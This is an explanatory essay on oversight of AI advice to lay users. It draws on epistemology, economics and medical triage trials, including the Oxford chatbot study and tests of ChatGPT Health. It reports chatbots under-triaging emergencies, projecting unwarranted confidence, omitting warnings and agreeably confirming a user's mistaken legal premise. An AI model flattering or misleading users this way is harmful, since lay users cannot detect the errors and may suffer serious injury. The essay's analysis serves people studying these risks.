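# Oversight when the person receiving AI advice cannot evaluate it

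## What it means to take advice one cannot check

AI chatbots now give advice about illness, contracts and debts to people with no training in medicine, law or finance. Some of that advice is wrong, and the people reading it often lack the knowledge to notice. A common safeguard against faulty AI is *oversight*, in which someone checks a system's output or conduct and has the power to correct or stop it. When a patient consults a chatbot alone, it is not obvious who would do this.

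In an invented case, a man of 58 tells a chatbot that he has suddenly noticed a shower of dark specks and some flashes of light in his left eye. The chatbot gives a courteous, well-organised answer. It says that floaters are common at his age, that they come from changes in the jelly inside the eye, that most fade within weeks, and that he should book a routine eye test if they persist. Nearly every sentence is true, but the advice is wrong, because specks that appear suddenly along with flashes can mean a torn retina, and an eye doctor would want to see him that day. He does not know that the suddenness and the flashes matter, and a correct answer would have looked much the same to him.

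The man is a *lay user*, someone who lacks the training to judge whether the advice they receive is right. An eye surgeon reading an answer about inheritance tax is a lay user too. The chatbot was wrong about the *disposition*, the level of care a patient should seek, which ranges from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Advising less urgent care than the condition needs is called *under-triage*.

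*Overreliance* means following AI advice when it is wrong, or trusting it more than its accuracy warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use the word only for behaviour and treat excessive trust as one of its causes, since people also rely on a system to save time or effort. *Underreliance* is the opposite failure, ignoring good advice. *Deference* means accepting whatever the AI answers without judging the case oneself. It can be sensible, since deferring to an adviser that is right 99 times in 100 yields 99 good decisions and one act of overreliance. *Discrimination* here means accepting right advice more often than wrong advice.

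AI safety researchers study a related problem, *scalable oversight*, which is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The researchers are mostly concerned with future systems that surpass every human expert, whereas the man's adviser only has to know more about eyes than he does.

### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor, the decision the man with the specks was making. The US health research organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.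 According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people worldwide bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT each day.

These surveys cover only health. The nearest thing to a figure for questions about money is OpenAI's count of health insurance questions (comparing plans, handling claims, disputing bills), which Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports as 1.6 to 1.9 million a week.

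The polls differ on who asks chatbots about health. In the Pew data, 44% of college graduates do so, against 23% of people who stopped at high school or earlier. KFF found that about three in ten people at every level of education and income do so monthly. Many users have no doctor to turn to. In an earlier poll, published in March, KFF (2026) found that a third of users with household incomes below $40,000 gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for using AI for health. Among all users who had asked about physical health, 58% later saw a doctor or other provider, compared with 42% of those who had asked about mental health.

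Many people also think they can tell good answers from bad. In the May poll, 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from a chatbot, as were 69% of monthly users. A poll cannot show whether they are right, because someone who accepts every answer may feel just as sure as someone who sorts them well. Similarly, 95% of the health users in Kikuchi and colleagues' study found the information at least somewhat helpful, but that group would include a man wrongly reassured about his torn retina.

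### Advice as a credence good

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards *credence goods*, and added them to an existing classification of goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older classes with petrol, whose qualities everyone knows, clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a buyer can judge by drinking it. Car repairs and medical treatment are credence goods. A garage's customer can see whether the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new engine.

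*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), an earlier survey of the field, sorts the resulting problems into undertreatment, overtreatment and overcharging. It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. One would expect this pattern if surgeons propose fewer needless operations to people who can check their advice, though doctors' families may also be healthier.

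A chatbot does not sell operations, so the motive for overtreatment is weaker, but the gap in information is the same. The man can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose his retina is intact. The specks fade and he concludes that the chatbot was right not to send him to a clinic, when he was lucky. If it had sent him and the doctor had found nothing, he might have concluded that it was alarmist, although the advice would have been correct. He would discover his mistake only if he had a tear that went untreated, and by then he might have lost sight in the eye.

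Most of the remedies that Dulleck and Kerschbamer list leave the customer no better informed. The physician's oath and the law behind it guard against undertreatment, as warranties do for repairs. Keeping pharmacies separate from doctors removes the profit in prescribing. In their model, the market can keep experts honest by itself only under certain conditions. One is that the customer can verify which treatment he received or that a liability rule protects him from an inadequate one. A chatbot's transcript shows what it advised, but verification in the model works through the prices experts set for different treatments. Chatbot users pay no separate prices for "stay at home" and "go to hospital", so they depend mostly on liability for protection.

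### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

A person who cannot assess an answer may still be able to assess its source. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disagrees. He argues that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a claim can still have separate reasons to think the expert has good ones. His test case is a novice who has no usable opinion of his own and faces two supposed experts who disagree. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

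A novice mostly cannot assess the experts' arguments, because their premises belong to a field he does not know. He can still notice when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, which Goldman accepts as a modest sign of superior expertise. Goldman is much warier of quickness and smoothness, which a coached witness can acquire without knowing anything more. A chatbot usually has no opponent, so the user is left with the less reliable sign. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how language models mimic experts through citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and present fabrications as fluently as facts. Debate, a scalable-oversight method, is in effect an attempt to restore the opponent by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge.

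Counting heads looks more promising. If a second expert agrees with the first, surely that is extra evidence? Goldman shows that it depends on how the second one came to agree. Let $H$ be the disputed claim, $X$ the event that the first expert believes it, and $Y$ the event that the second does. The strength of the two opinions together, as evidence for $H$, is the ratio

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X, H)}{P(Y\mid X, \neg H)}$$

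The first fraction is the evidence from the first expert alone. If the second expert is equally likely to follow the first whether $H$ is true or false, the second fraction equals one and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, with a guru's disciples as the extreme case. In *When experts disagree*, Coady grants that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but holds that Goldman's general principle is false and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption.

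Even if agreement among advisers generally counts as evidence, a second chatbot is a doubtful second opinion. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers usually train these models mainly on the Web, so two of them may repeat the same mistake. Their agreement is evidence only to the extent that one would have caught the other's error.

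Credentials can help in part when people cannot check an AI's advice. A medical licence relies on the judgement of examiners who know medicine, and experts can examine a chatbot too. But a licence also lets patients guess how a doctor will do on questions the examiners did not ask, because people who pass such exams have had similar training and tend to fail in similar ways. The same guess is risky with a model, which may get an easy question wrong even after answering a hard one correctly.

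Bias is one of the easier things for a novice to find evidence of. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Anyone can work out that a chatbot company wants its customers to come back. The bias to watch for is agreeableness, because models tend to reinforce what users already believe, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out. A man who hopes his specks are nothing will find it hard to allow for this bias.

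Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about who is an expert. Few people can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Outsiders can therefore confirm the expertise of someone who keeps getting such things right, even if they don't share it. But a chatbot user sees its successes only on questions he can check, such as recipes or directions, and then extends his trust to questions he cannot. A researcher can test a chatbot on hundreds of cases with known diagnoses, which nobody could do with a family doctor. Track records are therefore the kind of evidence that carries over best to chatbots, though the user has to rely on a tester for them, and they apply only to the version tested. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise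 want trust in AI to rest on demonstrated competence and falsifiability, which someone other than the lay user would have to establish.

### What it takes to beat deference

Suppose a user has good grounds to think the AI is usually right. Should they still try to catch its errors? Let the AI be right with probability $p$ and the user alone with probability $u$. The user accepts right advice with probability $a_R$ and wrong advice with probability $a_W$, and otherwise falls back on their own answer. If the two err independently, the user's final accuracy is

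$$A = p\,a_R + p(1-a_R)\,u + (1-p)(1-a_W)\,u$$

The three terms cover the cases where the user accepts right advice, rejects right advice but is right anyway, and rejects wrong advice because they know the right answer.

A user who cannot tell right advice from wrong accepts both at the same rate $a$, and the formula simplifies to $A = a\,p + (1-a)\,u$. This is a weighted average of $p$ and $u$, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. Such a user is Goldman's non-discriminating reflector, and general scepticism does not help. With $p = 0.9$ and $u = 0.4$, accepting all the advice gives 90% accuracy, while rejecting a random fifth of it lowers accuracy to 80%.

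Some discrimination is not enough either. Let the user accept 80% of right advice and only 50% of wrong advice, which is a real ability to tell them apart. Accuracy is then 81.2%, still far below deference. To do better than $p$, the user needs

$$\frac{1-a_W}{1-a_R} > \frac{p\,(1-u)}{(1-p)\,u} = \frac{0.9\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.4} = 13.5$$

To do better than accepting every answer, the user must reject wrong advice at more than 13.5 times the rate at which they reject right advice. Suppose the AI answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the user gets 40% right unaided. A user who rejects 5% of the right answers rejects 45, gets 18 of those questions right unaided, and so loses 27 correct answers. Making up that loss requires rejecting 67.5 of the 100 wrong answers, because the user gets only 40% of those questions right. A user who rejects more than about 7.4% of the right answers cannot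 make up the loss even by rejecting every wrong one. Even perfect discrimination would raise accuracy only from 90% to 94%.

The threshold is the AI's odds of being right divided by the user's. For a user who is right 40% of the time, it is 13.5 if the AI is right 90% of the time and 148.5 if the AI is right 99% of the time. With the 90% AI, it falls to 2.25 for a user who is right 80% of the time, so the same checking can help a nurse but not a patient. These figures assume that the user's errors are independent of the AI's, which is optimistic because hard questions tend to be hard for everyone. If the user is right 40% of the time overall but only 20% of the time on questions the AI gets wrong, the threshold rises from 13.5 to 26.

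Deference is still not always wise. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a missed retinal tear is far worse than a wasted trip, so a cautious patient may sensibly accept lower accuracy to avoid missing a tear. An AI with an average accuracy of 90% can also be worse than the user on some kinds of question. Measuring the real values requires experiments in which someone knows the right answers. Examples include the Oxford trial of medical chatbots with members of the public, and sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a more knowledgeable model and experts score the result.

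### Who else could check

The arithmetic changes if rejected advice goes to a doctor and not back to the patient. With a doctor who is also right 90% of the time, the threshold drops to 1, and any discrimination at all beats deference. That is the case for moving the check to somebody else, and there are several candidates:

- The developer, who builds the model, can test it before release and retrain it or hold it back. The *deployer*, who offers it to users for a purpose, can test it for that purpose, and one company may be both. Such tests measure performance over many cases and cannot catch the one wrong answer about this man's eye.
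- An expert can check or supply answers before the user receives them, an arrangement known as an *expert in the loop*. This can stop a single bad answer, but it uses up the professional time whose scarcity sent many people to the chatbot.
- An expert can review the conversation after it has ended, which is *asynchronous oversight*. If the patient is still waiting for the advice, the review can prevent harm. If he has already acted on it, the expert can only call him back or improve later answers.
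- A regulator can set conditions for offering the service, demand records and withdraw permission.
- A court can award damages once harm has happened, which also gives developers and deployers a reason to take care beforehand. But it needs a plaintiff, and a person who never learns that the advice was wrong does not sue.

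## Members of the public using medical chatbots: the Oxford trial and the ChatGPT Health test

Many people ask chatbots about symptoms with nobody else watching, so any check on the answer falls to them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from the University of Oxford, of how well people manage. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of patients with everyday medical problems. Participants had to decide what they would do if they were that patient at home.

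The trial randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups talked to a chatbot, each running on a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Participants in the fourth group, the controls, used whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers between August and October 2024.

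Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised each one until they agreed that the best next step in care was unambiguous. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. The doctors included irrelevant details so that participants had to identify the relevant ones. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged their lists.

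Participants answered two questions. The first offered five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Only the doctors' choice counted as right. The second asked for every medical condition relevant to the decision, and an answer passed if it included at least one condition from the merged list. Wrong guesses were not penalized. This marking was generous, but participants gained little from it because they named only 1.33 conditions on average.

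The researchers also gave the full text of each scenario directly to the models, which did far better alone than people using the same models. On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right disposition in 56.3%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
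| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* reports that participants who were not given a chatbot named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, more often than those who used one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. About 43% of all these choices were correct, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to underestimate the urgency of the problem.

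### Where the right answers went

The first problem was that users often left out information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each pairing of model and scenario, and in 16 of them the opening message gave only part of this information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model the location, severity or frequency of the pain, all of which help to identify gallstones.

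Descriptions that differed by one detail could receive very different advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can mean bleeding around the brain. One added that it had come on suddenly, and the model correctly advised emergency care. The model recommended that the other, who didn't mention this, lie down in a dark room. Like the man with the specks in his eye, the second user may not have known that suddenness mattered. The researchers treat the episode as inconsistency in the model, which is fair because a stiff neck with such a headache is alarming however it began, but a doctor would also have asked when the headache started.

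The models made other mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In another, a model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in the user's message, which were not central to the case. One model recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

The model mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' final answers contained one. Users must therefore have left it out in at least 47% of the conversations in which the model had mentioned it.

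The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those suggestions were right. Of the conditions users listed in their final answers, 38.7% were right, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. If every condition they listed came from the chatbot, users kept roughly 69% of its right suggestions and 56% of its wrong ones. They therefore discriminated only weakly, rejecting wrong suggestions about 1.4 times as often as right ones. In the earlier example of an adviser that is right 90% of the time, the accuracy formula required a ratio of 13.5.

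Some users relied on the chatbot's manner, including one who justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". A chatbot's stated confidence, at least, is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), chatbots gave their own answers high confidence ratings in 95.6% of 1,665 cases, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency.

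A few participants found better methods. One appears to have held back some symptoms on purpose and used them later to test the model's suggestions. Another, with the kidney-stone scenario, corrected Llama 3 after it had misread the symptoms. But the group as a whole did not seem to notice how little the chatbots had helped. Participants who used GPT-4o were more willing than the controls to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done no better on disposition and worse at identifying conditions.

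### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

Developers often support claims about their models' medical ability with scores on licensing exams. To test whether such scores predict how well people do with a model's help, Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the trial's ten conditions from MedQA, a widely used collection of exam questions, and gave them to the three models. The models mostly reached the usual pass mark of 60%, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

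An exam question gives the important findings in clinical language and offers a short list of answers. It tests whether a model can make a diagnosis from a complete description, which the models could also do in the trial. Most failures occurred before that step, when users had to write the description, or after it, when they had to choose among the models' suggestions.

Simulated patients are meant to cover these steps. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use lay language, act as if it had no medical knowledge and invent no symptoms. Over 300 conversations, the simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than the humans on both measures. They also behaved much more alike than the humans did. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right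 disposition or none did. Their disposition results only weakly predicted which scenarios humans would find hard, and their condition results did not predict this at all.

The paper does not settle why. One plausible reason is that telling a model to act as if it has no medical knowledge does not remove what it learned from medical texts, so the simulated patient still tends to mention the symptoms that belong together. A developer who relies on exams and simulations could therefore release a chatbot without noticing that people cannot use it well. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers and regulators test such systems with human users before release.

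### Invented patients and older models

The participants were not ill, received £2.25 each and risked nothing by answering wrongly, so they may have typed less and read less carefully than a worried patient would. But they also had a page of text listing the symptoms, while a real patient has to work out which sensations to report and may be in pain or frightened. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The controls worked in the same artificial setting, so the setting alone does not explain why they named relevant conditions more often than the chatbot users did.

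A more serious objection is that much stronger models have replaced the 2024 models used in the trial. Bean and colleagues accept that their results give only a lower bound on performance. Better models should certainly improve on 56% for disposition. More knowledge would help little with identifying conditions, since the models working alone already succeeded in 95% of cases. To improve there, a newer model would have to ask better questions or make its conclusion harder to miss. No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with models from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence on newer models is indirect.

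Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, wrote four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger over later turns. In July 2026 they tested the cases on three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One case begins with a short message about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The patient later reveals that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin injection, so they may have diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines in its first reply.

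A short instruction to ask first and advise later reduced the nine replies to none. Even then, only one of the three models immediately asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. The study used four cases and one run for each model, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is. The models did better in the chest-pain case, where all three opened with warnings and questions. They were least careful when the patient's account sounded harmless, and a lay user would find that hard to correct.

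*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of people with symptoms of their own, provides better evidence that questioning helps. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini. The baseline version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Two versions worked through the questions doctors learn to ask, such as when the symptom began, where it is and what makes it worse. One of these asked everyone the same questions, and the other could skip irrelevant ones. The other two versions chose their own questions.

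The researchers compared the chatbot's list of possible diagnoses with the diagnosis each participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. Of the 1,228 participants who reported one, clinicians assessed the cases of 517, counting the chatbot as right if the diagnosis was among its first five. The four versions that drew out more information were on average 27.57% more accurate than the baseline. Accuracy was 77.5% for the versions that used the doctors' questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot also outscored clinicians who wrote their own lists from the same transcripts, although those clinicians could not ask the participants anything.

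Incomplete description, the first loss in the Oxford trial, therefore looks at least partly repairable. The main accuracy results do not show whether the last loss, when users choose among the chatbot's suggestions, is repairable too, because Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and not what the user did with it. Even if a list of five includes the correct diagnosis, the user still has to pick it out, and the Oxford participants chose badly from about two options.

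Few studies follow patients to the decision itself. Cotte and colleagues found that an AI platform for assessing one's own symptoms reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of healthcare, according to Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026). This is some evidence that a tool designed for the task can help people decide. Google has also tried a chatbot on 98 clinic patients, but physicians watched every chat and there was no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026), so the trial does not show how patients manage alone.

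### The ChatGPT Health test

On 7 January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product that gives health guidance, including how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested its triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, starting two days after the launch. The researchers, most of them at the Mount Sinai health system in New York, typed in prepared cases and recorded the advice, and no lay users took part.

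The researchers wrote 60 vignettes (short written cases) from 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added measurements and laboratory results. They entered each vignette under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers to care, such as problems with insurance or transport. Three physicians set the correct answer for each vignette on a four-step scale: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. Half the vignettes had one correct answer, and the others allowed two neighbouring ones.

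Where there was one correct answer, ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency but badly on the least and most urgent ones. It was right in 93% of cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 77% of those that needed one within two days. It told 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, and it under-triaged 52% of emergencies by advising a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

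The 52% under-triage rate is 33 of 64 answers, which cover only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Pooling the six scenarios gives an under-triage rate of 17%. The test shows that the product can miss an emergency that is dangerous because of how it is developing, but neither rate applies to emergencies in general, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

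The asthma answers show why a lay user would struggle to catch the error. The 36-year-old patient has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in his blood is slightly raised, a sign that he is no longer breathing well enough. One ChatGPT Health explanation included this sign, followed by the reassurance that the findings did not prove immediate respiratory failure and that the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor might object that the raised carbon dioxide undermines that reassurance, but to someone without training, the mention of it could make the reassurance more convincing.

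The study's other widely repeated number is an odds ratio of 11.7 for cases in which friends or family had played the symptoms down. It compares the odds that the advice shifted, in either direction, with and without such a remark, and it applies only to vignettes with two acceptable answers. The advice shifted in 3.3% of answers without the remark and 13.3% with it, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 4.5. The published 11.7 comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6.

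Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. In clear-cut cases that needed care within two days or sooner, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage. So a relative's reassurance can change the product's advice when the right answer is debatable, but the odds ratio is not evidence that such reassurance makes dangerous advice 11.7 times as likely.

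Ramaswamy and colleagues also examined a banner that directs people in a suicidal crisis to a telephone helpline, a safeguard that does not depend on the user's judgement. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added normal test results that had no bearing on the risk. A user who had seen the banner once would have no reason to expect it to disappear.

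### A single letter or a conversation

OpenAI responded to the study by saying that people use the product over several turns of conversation. The test did not allow this. The prompt, which appears in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, required ChatGPT Health to answer with a single letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

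The journal's reviewers had raised similar points, according to the *Peer Review File*. One doubted that real patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they needed standard messages to isolate the effect of each variation. They also argued that the model was unlikely to do better with real, incomplete messages than with their complete, well-organised vignettes. The Oxford trial supports their point that users leave out information. But their reply does not fully meet the objection, because a chatbot that asks questions can recover some of the missing information, as one did in *SymptomAI*.

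The same reviewer noted that the 16 variations mostly made no difference to the advice, so the 960 answers amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They used general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because ChatGPT Health was not available to them in Australia, so their study re-examines the method but does not retest ChatGPT Health itself.

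Their first study seemed to vindicate OpenAI. On an asthma case they had written, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in only 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in no runs when picking a letter and in 25 when answering freely. Two Claude models recommended it in 25 runs in both formats.

In the second study they ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, and the result reversed. They used the original prompt, a rewrite in a patient's own words with a free answer, and the same rewrite with a one-letter answer. The original wording with a free answer gave results in between. The table shows how often the models chose the emergency department in the four emergency vignettes, out of 12 answers each. Two AI models scored the free answers, and the table gives the first one's count where they differed.

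| Emergency | Original prompt | Patient's words, free answer | Patient's words, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with test results | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Under-triage, both scorers | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The 50% looks similar to the original finding, but the advice was less alarming than the term "under-triage" suggests. All the answers that recommended something less urgent than the emergency department still advised care within 48 hours, and for the two symptoms-only cases they advised care the same day. A typical reply told the ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to take. This counted as under-triage because the scorers were told to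 grade only the main recommendation.

A physician who reviewed 23 of the free answers from the 60 vignettes judged 20 of them safe. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would delay in such cases. Part of the measured error therefore reflects disagreement between doctors, which a lay user could not resolve either.

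About 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, such as a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard this as a sensible first turn in a conversation and want future tests to include scripted replies from the patient. Such an answer also leaves part of the triage to the user, who has to own a meter, take the reading correctly and notice that the criterion for going to hospital has been met. Many Oxford participants failed to list a relevant medical condition on the answer form after it had come up in the chat, so users may well fail at this too.

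Newer models tested alone still under-triage some patients. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 comparison on respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. On high-risk cases the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), Heerschap, Foote and colleagues tested a language-model triage tool on 10,030 emergency department records. It under-triaged 13.1% of all records and 67.1% of those in the most urgent group. Nearly all the errors in that group were off by one level on a five-level scale that hospitals use to prioritise patients, so they would not mean sending someone home.

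The original team's published results describe ChatGPT Health as it was between 9 and 11 January 2026. The team plans to test later versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

### Errors of omission

A user can sometimes catch a false statement by looking it up. Omissions, such as a missing warning, test or question, are harder to notice because the user has to know what a good answer would contain. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of harmful medical advice, suggests that omissions are also more common. Its first version tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had consulted a specialist, and omissions accounted for about three quarters of the errors. The project has since run a randomised study of people working with AI, but all 101 participants were qualified physicians, who know much better than the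 public what an answer should contain.

There is some direct evidence that laypeople miss such differences. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and how well they judged urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. With ChatGPT, laypeople tended to find answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more complete and accurate. Ten mostly young raters are too few to show how general this is, but the result should worry developers who judge medical quality by customers' ratings.

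In 2025, Eichenberger and colleagues described a case of poisoning in a 60-year-old man who had read that table salt was bad for him and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic when taken over a long period, and used it for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later developed hallucinations.

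The doctors never saw his conversation. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) infers from the dates that he used ChatGPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long since replaced. When the doctors asked ChatGPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, which is correct in some chemical settings, such as cleaning. The answer mentioned that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. A chemist might have wondered why someone was asking, but a man planning his meals could easily have taken the answer as complete.

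## Whether citations and explanations help people reject wrong answers

When users cannot judge an answer, a developer can attach a link to a source, an explanation or a statement of how sure the model is. These aids might help users tell right answers from wrong ones, or they might only make users accept more or fewer answers, right and wrong alike. The two effects are easy to confuse, because when the AI is usually right, an aid that makes users accept more of all its answers also makes their decisions more accurate.

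### How advice looks to people who cannot check it

Shekar and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, asked people to rate medical answers from doctors and high- and low-accuracy answers from an AI. Participants could not tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, including validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The inaccurate AI answers also scored slightly higher than the doctors' on average, though that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy may have affected the ratings somewhat, but someone who read only an inaccurate AI answer would have had little reason to prefer a doctor's.

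Legal advice produces a similar preference. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with 288 UK residents. The researchers wrote 18 questions on traffic, planning and property law, and got one answer to each from ChatGPT-4o and one from a specialist lawyer. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. When the source was hidden, ChatGPT's answers averaged 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74, and a replication with new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. When the source was named, the averages were 7.42 and 7.30, not a significant difference. In the third experiment, participants tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart and did only a little better than chance, with a 59% probability of ranking a lawyer's answer above one of ChatGPT's as more likely to be a lawyer's.

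Schneiders and colleagues did not assess whether the advice was right, so the preference for ChatGPT is not in itself overreliance. One of their questions shows how it could lead to overreliance. A man asked about a ticket his father had received under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer assumed that he meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained what that section prohibits. ChatGPT repeated the name the man had given and described an offence under it, which would have confirmed his mistake in confident legal prose. ChatGPT's answers were also harder to read than the lawyers', and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have confused complexity with quality.

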